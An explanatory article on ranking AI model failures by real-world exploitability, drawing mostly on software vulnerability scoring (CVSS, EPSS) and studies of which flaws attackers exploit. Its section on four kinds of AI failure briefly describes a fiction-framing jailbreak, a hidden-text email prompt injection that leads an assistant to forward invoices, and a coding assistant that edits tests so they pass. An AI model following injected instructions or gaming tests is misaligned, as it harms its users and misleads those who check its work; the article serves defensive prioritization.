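# Prioritizing AI model failures by real-world exploitability

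## Severity, exploitability and the failures of AI models

An AI model failure is a reproducible behaviour that the model's developer or deployer meant to prevent, whether or not an attacker provokes it. Examples include a chatbot explaining how to make a poison and an email assistant forwarding private messages to a stranger. Developers and deployers generally know of more failures than they can fix at once, so they have to decide which to fix first. Ranking failures by real-world exploitability means considering how likely each one is to cause harm in actual use, as well as how bad the harm would be.

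An AI developer's safety team ranks failures to decide which to train away or block before the next release. A company that builds a product on someone else's model usually cannot change the model much, so it ranks failures to decide which tools, data and permissions the model may have. A bug-bounty desk, which pays outside researchers for reporting flaws, decides which reports to pay for and which an engineer should see the same day.

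Companies cannot fix every flaw because repairs are expensive, and the expense is best documented for ordinary software. Companies have to test each patch against the rest of their software, and some repairs require manual work. Mell and Spring (2025), in *Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities*, cite research in which attackers were observed exploiting only 5% of known vulnerabilities, while companies repaired 16% a month. Repairing 16% would be enough if it included the 5% that attackers exploit, but Mell and Spring point out that nobody has had the measurements to tell whether it does.

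Filters that guard AI models against misuse also block some harmless requests from ordinary users. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) describes how Anthropic released its Claude Fable 5 model with broader filters than at any of its earlier launches. Anthropic accepted that these filters would block more harmless requests so that fewer harmful ones would get through.

### Severity, exploitability and exploitation

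Severity is how much harm a failure would do if it occurred or if someone exploited it. Exploitability is how likely a failure is to be turned into harm, given who can reach the system, what resources an attack takes and what attackers gain. Exploitation is an observed case of someone using a failure to cause harm outside a test. Exploitability depends largely on deployment conditions, which are the access, inputs, tools, permissions, safeguards and users that determine whether a failure matters in a system in use.

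Two software flaws show how much severity and exploitability can differ. Each has an entry, called a CVE, in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities. Each also has a severity score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) and a score from the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), a model that estimates the probability that a flaw will be exploited in the next 30 days.

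CVE-2023-45853 is a flaw in MiniZip, an add-on that comes with the zlib compression library. A ZIP file with an overlong file name can corrupt memory and might let an attacker run code. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) gave the flaw a CVSS severity score of 9.8 out of 10. Yet WatchStack's *CVE-2023-45853* (2023) lists an EPSS probability of exploitation of 1.40% and no public exploit code. CVELogic's *CVE-2023-45853* (2023) lists a probability of 2.92%, after a rise of about 1.5 percentage points in one day.

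CVE-2021-26085 is a flaw in Confluence Server, a program for sharing documents at work, that lets a remote attacker read restricted files without logging in. INCIBE's *CVE-2021-26085* (2021) gives it a medium CVSS score of 5.3, while SIRP's *CVE-2021-26085* (2021) puts its EPSS probability at 93.98%. Since March 2022, the US cybersecurity agency CISA has listed it in the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue, which contains CVEs with confirmed exploitation. Ransomware gangs have used it. A team that fixes flaws in order of CVSS score would still reach the zlib flaw long before this one.

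Deployment conditions partly explain the gap. MiniZip does not seem to be part of the default zlib build, according to a complaint on a security mailing list (Openwall, 2023). The software company Red Hat scored the same flaw at 5.3 for its own products. Red Hat's *CVE-2023-45853* explains that its Linux system does not expose zlib through any network service by default, that an attacker would have to trick a user into opening the file, and that the damage would be limited to what that user's program could access. The severity could be different for another deployer. The Python package pyminizip, for instance, bundles the faulty code and makes it callable.

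The definition of exploitation above requires harm, which makes it narrower than the standard CISA applies to KEV entries. According to Wixey's *Prioritizing patching*, CISA accepts attempted as well as successful attacks as evidence, but not scanning alone or the existence of demonstration code.

### How CVSS builds a score

CVSS dates from 2005 and belongs to FIRST, a non-profit association of incident response teams. An analyst answers a fixed set of questions about a vulnerability, and a published procedure turns the answers into a number. The core questions are the base metrics, which describe the features of a vulnerability that stay the same wherever the software runs. Version 3.1 has eight. Four concern the attack: whether it can come over a network, how complex it is, what privileges the attacker needs beforehand, and whether a user has to do something. Three concern the damage to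 confidentiality, integrity and availability, and the last, scope, records whether the damage spreads beyond the vulnerable component.

Sophos' *Prioritizing patching* outlines the calculation. Each answer has a numerical value, and the values feed an exploitability score and an impact score. For a flaw whose effects stay inside the vulnerable component, the version 3.1 formulas are:

Exploitability = 8.22 × attack vector × attack complexity × privileges required × user interaction

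Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − confidentiality) × (1 − integrity) × (1 − availability)]

The base score is the sum of the two, rounded up to one decimal place, with a ceiling of 10 and a score of zero where there is no impact. A network attack counts 0.85 and a local one 0.55; needing no help from a user counts 0.85 and needing it 0.62. High damage to confidentiality, integrity or availability counts 0.56, low damage 0.22. Here is how the two flaws come out, with both sets of answers for zlib:

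| Flaw | Exploitability | Impact | Base score | EPSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zlib MiniZip, NVD's answers | 3.9 | 5.9 | 9.8 | 1.4% to 2.9% |
| zlib MiniZip, Red Hat's answers | 1.8 | 3.4 | 5.3 | 1.4% to 2.9% |
| Confluence file read | 3.9 | 1.4 | 5.3 | 94% |

In the NVD's ratings, the zlib and Confluence vulnerabilities have the same exploitability score, 3.9, the highest the CVSS formula allows, even though criminals routinely exploit the Confluence vulnerability and the zlib one had no public exploit.

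"Exploitability" is a misleading term in CVSS. It means the "ease and technical means" of an attack, according to FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (2023), and the scoring rules exclude nearly everything about real attackers. Analysts must assume that the attacker knows the vulnerability perfectly and that the system is in whatever configuration the attack requires. They leave out any defences a particular organisation has added. None of the metrics measures whether anyone wants to attack the product, how many people run it, or how much an attacker would gain from a break-in. The attack vector comes closest, because FIRST scores network attacks higher on the assumption that more people could launch them, but nobody counts the attackers. FIRST also maintains EPSS, where it uses the word differently. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* calls EPSS "a measure of exploitability", meaning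 the probability of observing any attempt at exploitation.

Version 4.0, from November 2023, splits the preconditions of an attack more finely and replaces scope with separate ratings for damage to other systems. It also drops the formula. According to FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 User Guide* (2023), the designers sorted some 15 million possible combinations of answers into 270 groups and asked experts to compare the severity of pairs of groups. The designers then ranked the groups with Elo, the method used to rate chess players from their game results. Five members of the committee marked where low, medium, high and critical should begin, and the designers averaged their choices. A version 4.0 score therefore summarizes expert opinion about relative severity, and the ranking behind it used no records of actual attacks.

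FIRST itself warns against using the base score alone to assess risk, and CVSS has two other groups of metrics for the missing context. The threat metrics, which version 3.1 calls temporal, change over time. Version 4.0 has only one, exploit maturity, which records whether attacks have been reported or an easy-to-use attack tool exists, whether only demonstration code is public, or whether none of these is known. If the analyst leaves it blank, CVSS uses the most severe value, so threat information can only lower the score.

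The environmental metrics adapt a score to one organisation. An analyst can specify how much confidentiality, integrity and availability matter for the system in question, and can override any base metric that does not fit it. The effect can be small, as in one of FIRST's examples, where a flaw in the MySQL database falls from 5.1 to 4.9 when the database is on a network that the internet cannot reach. The score can also fall to 0, as it does for a flaw in a library when the product never calls the faulty function.

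FIRST considers a score with all three metric groups "much closer" to a measure of risk, but few organisations produce one. Public databases typically supply only the base score and leave the rest to whoever runs the software. *Divining Risk* (2025), a report by the security vendor runZero, found that people seldom used the optional metrics or version 4.0. Most teams therefore have a severity score that already includes a component called "exploitability".

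### Four kinds of AI model failure

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that bypasses its safeguards against harmful requests. For example, someone asks a chatbot how to make a poison and gets a refusal, then asks for a scene in a novel where a chemist explains the recipe to an apprentice, and the chatbot writes the scene with the recipe in it. Other techniques spread the request over a long conversation or encode it in a form that the safety filters don't detect.

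In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material a model reads, and the model follows them against its user's wishes. For example, a person asks an assistant to summarise the day's email, and one message contains an instruction in white text on a white background to forward recent invoices to an outside address. The assistant forwards them. Some security bodies use the term more broadly. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common security risks, counts jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection. For ranking, it helps to keep the two apart because the user is the attacker in a jailbreak but the victim in the email example. The attacker in the email example needs only some way to get the model to read their text.

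An adversarial input is one that someone has altered so that a classifier, a model that sorts things into categories, puts it in the wrong one. For example, spammers swap a few letters for lookalikes from another alphabet so that a filter no longer recognises the message as spam but people can still read it.

A model's behaviour is misaligned when it acts against its developer's or user's intent although no attacker provoked it. For example, a programmer asks a coding assistant to fix a program until it passes its tests, and the assistant edits the tests instead. CVSS does not cover such behaviour because FIRST defines a vulnerability as a weakness that can be exploited and an attacker as a human, and no human is attacking here. The likelihood of harm depends on how often the model encounters such situations in ordinary work and what it has permission to do in them.

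For all four, the same behaviour can be trivial in one product and serious in another. Resilient Cyber compares a jailbreak of a customer service chatbot with the identical jailbreak of a model that can act on a company's live systems. Anthropic and several partners are drafting a severity scale for jailbreaks, modelled on CVSS, but its users will still have to supply the details of the product in which the model is deployed.

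### How AI failures differ from software flaws

AI failures differ from most software flaws in three ways that affect a ranking: the behaviour is probabilistic, a discrete patch is often unavailable, and one technique may work on many models.

Attackers can expect many software exploits to work every time. CVSS allows for exceptions, such as attacks that depend on winning a race between two processes. With language models, inconsistent results are normal because a model usually picks its words partly at random, so the same prompt may fail ten times and then succeed. A reproducible failure is therefore one that recurs at some rate, and even a low rate can be a concern. If a prompt works 2% of the time and each attempt is independent, an attacker who tries 100 times has an 87% chance of at least one success. A deployer who blocks the account after five refusals makes that failure much harder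 to exploit without changing the model.

Model failures are also harder to repair definitively than software bugs. The maintainers of zlib dealt with the MiniZip flaw by changing the code that failed to check a length. A language model has no such line of code for a jailbreak. Its developer can train the model further or add classifiers that screen requests and answers, which lowers the jailbreak's success rate but may not bring it to zero. After Amazon researchers reported a way round the safeguards of Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, Resilient Cyber reports. The same article covers a proof by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST, that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. The proof means that some bypass will always exist, but it may still be hard to find, and exploitability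 depends on that difficulty.

A software flaw normally belongs to particular versions of a particular product. A flaw in a shared library, such as pyminizip's copy of zlib, can affect many products, but a company can at least list the products that contain the library. Jailbreaks and adversarial inputs can carry over between models that share no code. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou et al., 2023) showed that strings of characters computed to break the safeguards of small open models also worked, with very uneven success, on commercial chatbots whose inner workings the researchers could not see. A report about one company's model may therefore describe a failure in several others, and their developers can find out only by trying the attack on their own models.

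## How well severity scores predict exploitation in software

Attackers exploit very few published software vulnerabilities, so a severity score helps set priorities only if it picks out those few. Several research teams have compared CVSS scores with records of attacks and found that attackers are somewhat more likely to exploit high-scoring vulnerabilities than low-scoring ones, but exploit only a minority of the high-scoring ones.

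### How many vulnerabilities attackers exploit

The security company VulnCheck keeps a list of vulnerabilities with evidence of exploitation. By the end of 2025, attackers had exploited about 1% of that year's CVEs (VulnCheck, 2026). The number of CVEs has more than doubled in 2026, mainly because people are using AI to search for flaws, but VulnCheck has seen no rise in the exploited share. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that on 13 November the company counted 100,222 CVEs for the year and 1,363 exploited vulnerabilities, or about 1.4%. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reports that attackers have exploited about 1% of the flaws that AI discovered.

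Microsoft's monthly security updates follow the same pattern. *There's only so much code* (Dontje, 2026) counts about 100 vulnerabilities a month in these updates before June 2026, then 975 in September and 1,415 in October. *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (Hinton, 2026) reports that attackers had exploited three of the September vulnerabilities and one of the October ones. The October update included 85 vulnerabilities rated "critical".

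These percentages depend heavily on the counting method. VulnCheck added 884 vulnerabilities to its list in 2025. Evidence that they had been exploited first appeared that year, whatever the age of the flaw, and just under half had 2025 identifiers (Garrity, 2026, *State of Exploitation 2026*). CISA's KEV catalogue is much shorter and gained 241 entries in 2025, 94 of them for CVEs from earlier years, according to Cisco Talos' *Patch, track, repeat*. The other 147 amount to 0.3% of the 48,196 CVEs from 2025. Google's researchers count only vulnerabilities that became public and came under attack within the same period. They found 127 in 2025 and 141 in the first eight months of 2026 (Greig, 2026, *Google*).

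VulnCheck's list is longer than CISA's partly because VulnCheck runs decoy servers and records attacks on them. In November 2026 it set up decoys running OpenEMR, a program for managing medical records, and recorded more than 1,000 attacks on eight vulnerabilities in 23 days. VulnCheck added all eight to its list. None was in CISA's catalogue when *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) described the attacks on 4 December.

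*A Visual Exploration of Exploitation in the Wild* (2024), by the Cyentia Institute, the research firm that developed the EPSS model, reports a much higher figure of about 6%. Of the 237,687 CVEs published up to May 2024, security companies that monitor network traffic had seen exploitation activity against 13,807 at some point, though they had seen none against about a third of the vulnerabilities in CISA's catalogue. Older vulnerabilities have had more time to attract attackers, which partly explains the difference from VulnCheck's 1%. About 30% of the exploited vulnerabilities in Cyentia's data went more than a year before the first known attack.

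Comparisons between years are also difficult. The number of published CVEs has grown partly because more organisations can now issue them, so the website Zero Day Clock shows published and exploited vulnerabilities separately and does not divide one by the other. VulnCheck's figures for 2026 are also hard to reconcile. Its *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) lists 495 newly exploited vulnerabilities for the first half of the year. The monthly pace must have more than doubled after June for the total to reach 1,363 by mid-November, unless the two counts follow different rules.

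None of these sources requires proof of harm, and all of them miss attacks that nobody detects. A vulnerability they list may still pose little danger to a particular company. Half of the exploited vulnerabilities in Cyentia's data were never attacked at more than 0.02% of the more than 100,000 organisations it monitors.

### Coverage and efficiency

Researchers judge a rule for choosing which flaws to fix by its coverage and efficiency. Coverage, or recall, is the share of exploited flaws that the rule selects. Efficiency, or precision, is the share of selected flaws that attackers exploit.

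Suppose a company knows of 1,000 flaws in its software, and attackers will exploit 50 of them. If its team fixes every flaw above a certain severity score, it fixes 500, including 40 of the 50 that attackers will exploit. Its coverage is 40 out of 50, or 80%, and its efficiency is 40 out of 500, or 8%. A better rule might select only 80 flaws, including 40 that attackers will exploit. Coverage would still be 80%, but efficiency would be 50%, and the team would have 420 fewer flaws to fix.

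If the team picked 500 flaws at random, it would catch about 25 of the 50 exploited ones, which is 50% coverage and 5% efficiency. The severity rule is only slightly better. Efficiency falls when exploitation is rarer. If attackers exploited only 10 of the 1,000 flaws, a severity rule that still caught 80% of them and selected the same proportion of unexploited flaws as before would have an efficiency below 2%.

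Cyentia's results for CVSS resemble those of the severity rule in this example. Many security standards recommend fixing every vulnerability with a CVSS score of 7 or more. That rule had 63% coverage and 10% efficiency, at a time when attackers had exploited about 6% of all CVEs.

### Allodi and Massacci's case-control study

Allodi and Massacci (2013), in *My Software has a Vulnerability, should I Worry?*, made one of the first detailed comparisons of CVSS scores with real attacks. They took 49,599 vulnerabilities and their scores from the NVD. They found code demonstrating attacks on 8,122 vulnerabilities in Exploit-DB, a public archive. They also compiled a list of 114 vulnerabilities targeted by exploit kits, tools that criminals buy on black markets to infect the computers of people who visit a web page. For evidence of exploitation, they used 1,277 vulnerabilities that the security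 company Symantec had recorded in viruses and network attacks.

Symantec had recorded attacks on 76% of the vulnerabilities in exploit kits. The figure was 4% for vulnerabilities that had public exploit code but were not in a kit, and 2% for those with neither. CVSS scores were less informative. About a fifth of the attacked vulnerabilities scored below 6, the study's low range, and more than half scored below 9.

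Raw comparisons like these can mislead. Symantec might never see an attack on a program its customers do not use, however severe the flaw, and it might have detected attacks better in some years than in others. Medical researchers faced a similar problem when they investigated whether smoking causes lung cancer, since smokers may differ from non-smokers in other ways that affect their health. They used case-control studies, which compare people who have a disease (the cases) with similar people who do not (the controls) to see whether the suspected cause is more common among the cases.

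In Allodi and Massacci's version, the cases were the vulnerabilities that Symantec had seen attackers use, and the risk factor was a CVSS score of 6 or more instead of smoking. For comparison, they drew random samples from the NVD, Exploit-DB and the exploit kits, choosing vulnerabilities with confidentiality, integrity and availability ratings similar to those of the cases. They repeated the sampling 400 times and took the median results. Unlike the controls in a medical study, these samples could include attacked vulnerabilities, so they could estimate the probability of an attack at different scores.

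The study's measure of "risk reduction" comes from research on seat belts, where it is the difference between the probability of dying in a crash without a belt and with one. For severity scores, it is the difference between the probability of exploitation for vulnerabilities that score 6 or more and for those that score less.

| Sample | Exploited, CVSS 6 or more | Exploited, CVSS below 6 | Median risk reduction |
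|---|---|---|---|
| All NVD vulnerabilities | 5.0% | 1.4% | 3.5 points |
| Public exploit code | 11.8% | 1.3% | 10.5 points |
| Black-market exploit kits | 81.7% | 20.0% | 61.7 points |

Allodi and Massacci compare these numbers with a 43% risk reduction for seat belts and conclude that fixing vulnerabilities solely because of a high CVSS score has a negligible benefit. "Negligible" is a little too strong. The 3.5-point reduction is small partly because exploitation is rare, and attackers were more than three times as likely to exploit a vulnerability that scored 6 or more as one that scored lower. The bigger problem for a repair team is that 95% of these higher-scoring vulnerabilities were not exploited. The score was also poor at ruling vulnerabilities out, since about three quarters of the unexploited ones in the sample scored 6 or more.

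The 61.7-point figure also needs care because it compares high-scoring and low-scoring vulnerabilities within exploit kits, and only ten of them had low scores. It therefore measures what CVSS adds once a team knows that criminals are selling an exploit. Symantec had seen attacks on 76% of the vulnerabilities in kits, which is better evidence that black markets are worth watching.

After an audience at the Black Hat security conference asked about other explanations, the researchers repeated the analysis with further controls for the year of disclosure and the software affected. The risk reduction for CVSS alone varied from 8.5 points to well below zero, depending on the combination of controls. A negative number means attackers were more likely to exploit the low-scoring vulnerabilities. For exploit kits, the statistically significant results stayed between about 55 and 80 points.

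Symantec's data mostly reflect mass attacks on ordinary customers. Allodi and Massacci warn that their conclusions do not apply to attackers who target a single organisation, and they note that for a nuclear power plant, any demonstrated attack is a concern. The study also used version 2 of CVSS, which FIRST has since replaced.

### Four scoring systems on the same vulnerabilities

*Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (Koscinski, Nelson et al., 2025) applied four scoring systems to 600 vulnerabilities that Microsoft disclosed between April and July 2024. The scores included Microsoft's own CVSS scores and the EPSS probabilities for 9 July, which were available for 458 of the vulnerabilities. They also included the Exploitability Index, which combines a neural network's analysis of a vulnerability's description with a record of how often attackers have exploited the same product.

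The fourth system was Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), a decision tree. Analysts answered questions about each vulnerability, such as whether attackers were already exploiting it and whether they could automate an attack. The tree converted the answers into one of four instructions, from "track" for the least urgent vulnerabilities to "act" for the most urgent. One question concerned the potential effect on the organisation's work and the public. Since this effect varies between organisations, the analysts ran the tree with low, medium and high answers to that question.

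The systems disagreed about most of the vulnerabilities. The researchers sorted the scores into bands and calculated Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was between −0.01 and 0.03 for every pair of systems. Only five vulnerabilities were in the top 100 of all four systems.

Kappa probably exaggerates the disagreement between CVSS and EPSS. The researchers divided both scales into ten equal bands, but most CVSS scores are high, while most EPSS probabilities are very low because exploitation is rare. The two systems could therefore rank the vulnerabilities in the same order and still have a kappa near zero. When the researchers compared only the order, they found a weak to moderate correlation.

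Thirteen of the 600 vulnerabilities were in CISA's KEV catalogue. CVSS scored 12 of them at 7 or more. EPSS gave nine of them a probability below 10% and one a probability above 70%, and the other three had no EPSS score. Koscinski and colleagues conclude that CVSS gave high scores to exploited vulnerabilities more consistently than EPSS did. But CVSS also scored over half of the whole sample at 7 or more, so a team that repaired every vulnerability with such a score would have made more than 300 repairs to fix 12 exploited vulnerabilities, an efficiency below 4%.

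With the high setting, SSVC assigned "act" to all 13 vulnerabilities. This was not a prediction, because the analysts had classified any vulnerability in the KEV catalogue as actively exploited.

In a separate test of EPSS, the researchers took all 1,226 vulnerabilities then in the catalogue and looked up each one's score at the start of every month before CISA listed it. Only 19.9% had ever reached a probability of 50%, and 22.4% had never received a score. This test is demanding because, when attackers exploit only one or a few in every hundred vulnerabilities, a forecast of 10% is already a strong warning. A forecast based on a published CVE also cannot come before an attack that starts on or before the day of publication, as happened with 29% of the vulnerabilities that VulnCheck added to its list in 2025. EPSS does better in Cyentia's tests, which cover a range of thresholds and count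 false alarms.

The table below gives the CVSS results as coverage and efficiency so that they are easier to compare. Some of the numbers are calculated from the studies' published counts. The last column shows the efficiency of choosing at random.

| Data and rule | Share selected | Coverage | Efficiency | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allodi and Massacci, CVSS 6 or more | 56% | 79% | 3.6% | 2.6% |
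| Allodi and Massacci, CVSS 9 or more | 14% | 48% | 8.7% | 2.6% |
| Cyentia Institute, CVSS 7 or more | about 37% | 63% | 10% | 6% |
| Koscinski and colleagues, CVSS 7 or more | over 50% | 92% | under 4% | 2.2% |

CVSS does better than chance in every row. In Allodi and Massacci's data, a threshold of 9 is more than three times as efficient as choosing at random, but it misses half of the exploited vulnerabilities. Lower thresholds catch more of them, but only by selecting a large part of the list.

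### Why severity predicts exploitation poorly

CVSS gives too many vulnerabilities similar scores. When Koscinski and colleagues tried to select the 20 vulnerabilities with the highest CVSS scores, they got 198 because of ties for twentieth place. The exploitability subscore distinguishes between vulnerabilities even less. Allodi and Massacci found that almost all vulnerabilities scored between 8 and 10 out of 10 on it, whether or not anyone had exploited them. About 97% of the exploited vulnerabilities allowed an attack over a network, but so did 87% of all vulnerabilities in the NVD. About 96% of the exploited ones needed no login, compared with 95% of all vulnerabilities.

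CVSS also doesn't account for how attackers weigh effort against reward. Allodi and Massacci classified exploited vulnerabilities by how difficult they were to attack and by impact, meaning how much damage an attack could do. Vulnerabilities of medium difficulty made up 32.5% of the exploited group when their impact was high, but only 6% when it was lower. Impact made little difference among easy vulnerabilities, where high, medium and low impact accounted for 18%, 23% and 17% of the exploited group. Allodi and Massacci suggest that attackers take on a harder job only for a larger gain, but will use an easy vulnerability for almost any gain. A score that adds ease and impact together misses this pattern because how much impact matters depends on the difficulty.

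Public exploit code predicts attacks less well than one might expect, because security researchers often write it to prove to a software company that a flaw deserves a reward, and their incentives differ from those of criminals. Vulnerabilities that are easy to exploit made up 71% of those with code in Exploit-DB but 57% of those that attackers had exploited.

Attackers also save effort by reusing exploits that already work. Allodi and Massacci later developed this idea with economist Julian Williams in a model of the "work-averse" attacker. An exploit takes a lot of work to develop but little to reuse, so an attacker who can still break into enough computers with an old one has little reason to develop another, even if someone publishes a more severe vulnerability in the same product.

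Cyentia's data fit this account. Of 8.6 million daily observations of exploitation activity, only 6% involved vulnerabilities that had been public for less than a year, and 38% involved vulnerabilities more than ten years old. In a typical month, most of the vulnerabilities attacked had been attacked before. Such data give a lot of weight to automated attacks that try the same old exploits on every reachable machine, so they describe mass attackers better than careful ones. The incentive to reuse exploits may also weaken if new ones become easier to write. Cornelißen reports that the median time from publication to exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026.

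If attackers behave this way, how likely they are to exploit a vulnerability depends partly on what else is available to them. They may have little interest in a severe vulnerability if an older one in the same program gives the same access. CVSS cannot account for this because analysts score each vulnerability separately. Allodi and Massacci therefore suggest studying how popular the software is and whether it has other vulnerabilities that are easier to exploit.

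### The reply that CVSS was never meant to forecast

Defenders of CVSS can answer that its designers built it to describe severity, not to predict attacks. Cyentia agrees that CVSS "just wasn't designed for that purpose", but considers the test fair because many people assume that attackers prefer high-scoring vulnerabilities. Governments have also encouraged organisations to use CVSS scores to prioritise fixes. Allodi and Massacci cite a US federal purchasing notice that required security products to follow a protocol whose guide told organisations to use CVSS base scores to help decide what to fix first.

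The reply does limit what the studies prove. They tested only base scores, so an organisation that also filled in the threat and environmental metrics might get better results. They also did not test whether CVSS measures severity well. A team needs to know when a vulnerability could do great damage, even if nobody has exploited it.

Severity is a sensible basis for some decisions. Since October 2026, the volunteers who maintain curl, a widely used program for transferring data, have handled reports of low- and medium-severity flaws in public, where more people can help fix them. They keep only reports of high-severity and critical flaws private. Their choice depends on how much damage an attacker could do by learning about a flaw early, which severity is meant to measure.

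The reply does not justify fixing vulnerabilities in order of their CVSS scores. In June 2026 CISA issued a directive that bases US federal agencies' deadlines for fixes on four other facts, which Cornelißen lists. Agencies must establish whether the system is reachable from the internet, whether the vulnerability is in the KEV catalogue, whether attackers can fully automate the attack, and whether a successful attack gives them partial or total control. Only the last of these concerns severity. In the worst case, an agency has three days to fix the vulnerability and must also check whether someone has already broken in.

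## How exploit prediction models work

To build an exploit prediction model, developers collect what was publicly known about each vulnerability on a given date, check which ones attackers then tried to exploit, and train the model to estimate how likely attackers are to try the others. By contrast, an analyst produces a CVSS score by applying fixed rules to a description of a flaw. EPSS is the main public example of an exploit prediction model, and Mell and Spring report that 111 security products included its scores by January 2025. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2023) describes the third version of EPSS in detail, and FIRST now publishes the fifth.

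### The event that EPSS predicts

An EPSS score is the probability that sensors will record at least one attempt to exploit a vulnerability in the next 30 days. The EPSS team chose 30 days because many companies install patches monthly. An attempt counts even if it fails or the targeted machine does not have the vulnerability. For example, a program that tries an old Confluence exploit on every internet address produces the event that EPSS predicts, even if it never finds a Confluence server. EPSS therefore predicts a much broader event than exploitation that causes harm.

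The attack records for version 3 came from Fortinet, AlienVault, GreyNoise and the Shadowserver Foundation, which run sensors around the world. Some sensors inspect network traffic for signatures, which are patterns typical of a known attack. Others are decoy computers. For each CVE on each day, the team recorded a 1 if any supplier had seen an attempt to exploit it and a 0 if none had. Between July 2016 and December 2022, 6.4 million of these entries were 1s. They covered 12,243 vulnerabilities, or 6.4% of those published by then.

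### The facts it uses

Version 3 made its predictions from 1,477 features, which are facts about a vulnerability in a form a program can use. Most are yes-or-no.

| Family | Features | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor | 1,096 | Whether the flaw is in a Microsoft product |
| Type of weakness | 188 | Whether it is cross-site scripting |
| Phrases in the description | 147 | "Remote attacker" |
| References | 17 | Number of links in the CVE entry |
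| CVSS base metrics | 15 | Whether an attacker needs privileges |
| Security testing tools | 4 | Whether the scanner Nuclei can detect it |
| Public exploit code | 3 | Whether Exploit-DB has an exploit |
| Lists of notable flaws | 3 | Whether it is in the KEV catalogue |
| Social media | 3 | Number of Twitter posts in the past week |
| Age | 1 | Days since publication |

CVSS is therefore an ingredient of EPSS, but the training data determine how much each CVSS metric counts.

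Some of these facts can change overnight, and the score changes with them. FIRST analysed how the version 2 score moved for Log4Shell, a flaw in a widely used logging library that attackers exploited heavily from December 2021. The score fell by more than 30 percentage points when an exploit disappeared from Metasploit, a popular security testing toolkit, and recovered when the exploit returned about 25 days later (summarised in Parla, 2024, *Efficacy of EPSS in High Severity CVEs found in CISA KEV*). The flaw had not changed, and people were publishing new variants of the exploit on GitHub throughout.

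EPSS does not use the sensors' own records of earlier attacks as features. According to FIRST's explanation, which Mell and Spring reprint, the team tried including them, but they outweighed all the other features. The trained model gave very low scores to every vulnerability without a recorded attack, even though sensors can miss attacks. FIRST wanted a warning that would be useful before anyone had seen an attack, so it left the records out. It advises people to use EPSS only where there is no evidence of exploitation, and to trust the evidence over the score where there is some. Version 3 still used some evidence of exploitation, since one of its features was whether a CVE was in the KEV catalogue. Empirical Security, which now develops EPSS, also sells a separate model whose 2,823 features include past exploitation.

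### How the model learns

The first version, from 2019, was simple enough to run in a spreadsheet. Cyentia Institute's *Exploit Prediction Scoring System* describes its training data: 25,159 CVEs published between June 2016 and June 2018, of which attackers exploited 921, or 3.7%, within a year. The model used 16 features and a standard statistical method called logistic regression:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b₁₆x₁₆

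Here p is the probability of exploitation within a year of publication, each x is the value of a feature, and each b is a weight that training fits to the data. Exploitation rates in the data varied widely with some features. Attackers exploited 37.1% of the vulnerabilities for which someone had published ready-to-use attack code, compared with 16.5% of those with demonstration code. They exploited 21.2% of Microsoft's vulnerabilities and 0.8% of Apple's.

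In this formula, a feature multiplies the odds of exploitation by the same amount whatever the other features are, but real features interact. For example, public attack code probably matters more for a flaw that attackers can reach over the internet than for one that requires physical access to the machine. Version 2 therefore switched to gradient-boosted decision trees, which version 3 kept. A decision tree sorts vulnerabilities into groups with a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether public exploit code exists and then whether the attack works remotely, and assigns a value to each group. The training program builds one tree, measures its errors, builds a second tree to correct them, and so on. Version 3 combined the results of 65 rounds into a single probability.

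A forecasting model can look better than it is if information from the future leaks into its training. Many people write about a vulnerability only after attacks on it begin, so a model given those later mentions would seem to have predicted the attacks. Jacobs and colleagues prevented this by splitting their data by time. They trained the final model on the year up to 31 October 2022 and skipped a month. They then scored every CVE using only what was known on 1 December and compared the scores with the attacks that sensors recorded up to 30 December.

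EPSS collects the features again each day and calculates a new score for every published CVE. FIRST puts the scores online as a free file.

### The 2023 evaluation

Sensors recorded attempts to exploit almost 8,000 vulnerabilities in the test month, about 4% of all published CVEs. The table shows how well different rules would have selected them. The two efficiency figures marked "about" are calculated from the study's other numbers.

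| Rule | Share of CVEs selected | Coverage | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS 7 or more | 58.1% | 82.1% | about 6% |
| EPSS 0.088 or more | 7.3% | 82% | about 46% |
| CVSS 9.1 or more | about 15% | 33.5% | 6.1% |
| EPSS, same number of CVEs | about 15% | 90.4% | 24.1% |
| EPSS 0.36 or more | 3.5% | 67.8% | 78.5% |
| In the KEV catalogue | 0.5% | 5.9% | 53.2% |
| Exploit in Metasploit | about 1% | 14.9% | 60.5% |

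The rules in the first two rows have the same coverage, but the CVSS rule requires about 110,000 repairs and the EPSS rule fewer than 14,000. Checking whether Metasploit has an exploit, which anyone can do, works surprisingly well. It identifies more of the attacked vulnerabilities than checking KEV does, with slightly better efficiency, though both lists miss most of them.

The results in a table like this depend on the chosen thresholds, so the researchers also plotted coverage against efficiency at every threshold and measured the area under the curve. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random ranking scores roughly the share of vulnerabilities that attackers exploit, which was 0.04 here. EPSS version 3 scored 0.779 and CVSS 0.051, so ranking all CVEs by CVSS was barely better than ranking them at random. The researchers also trained a transformer, the kind of neural network behind chatbots,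 on the same data. It scored 0.737, slightly worse than EPSS's decision trees.

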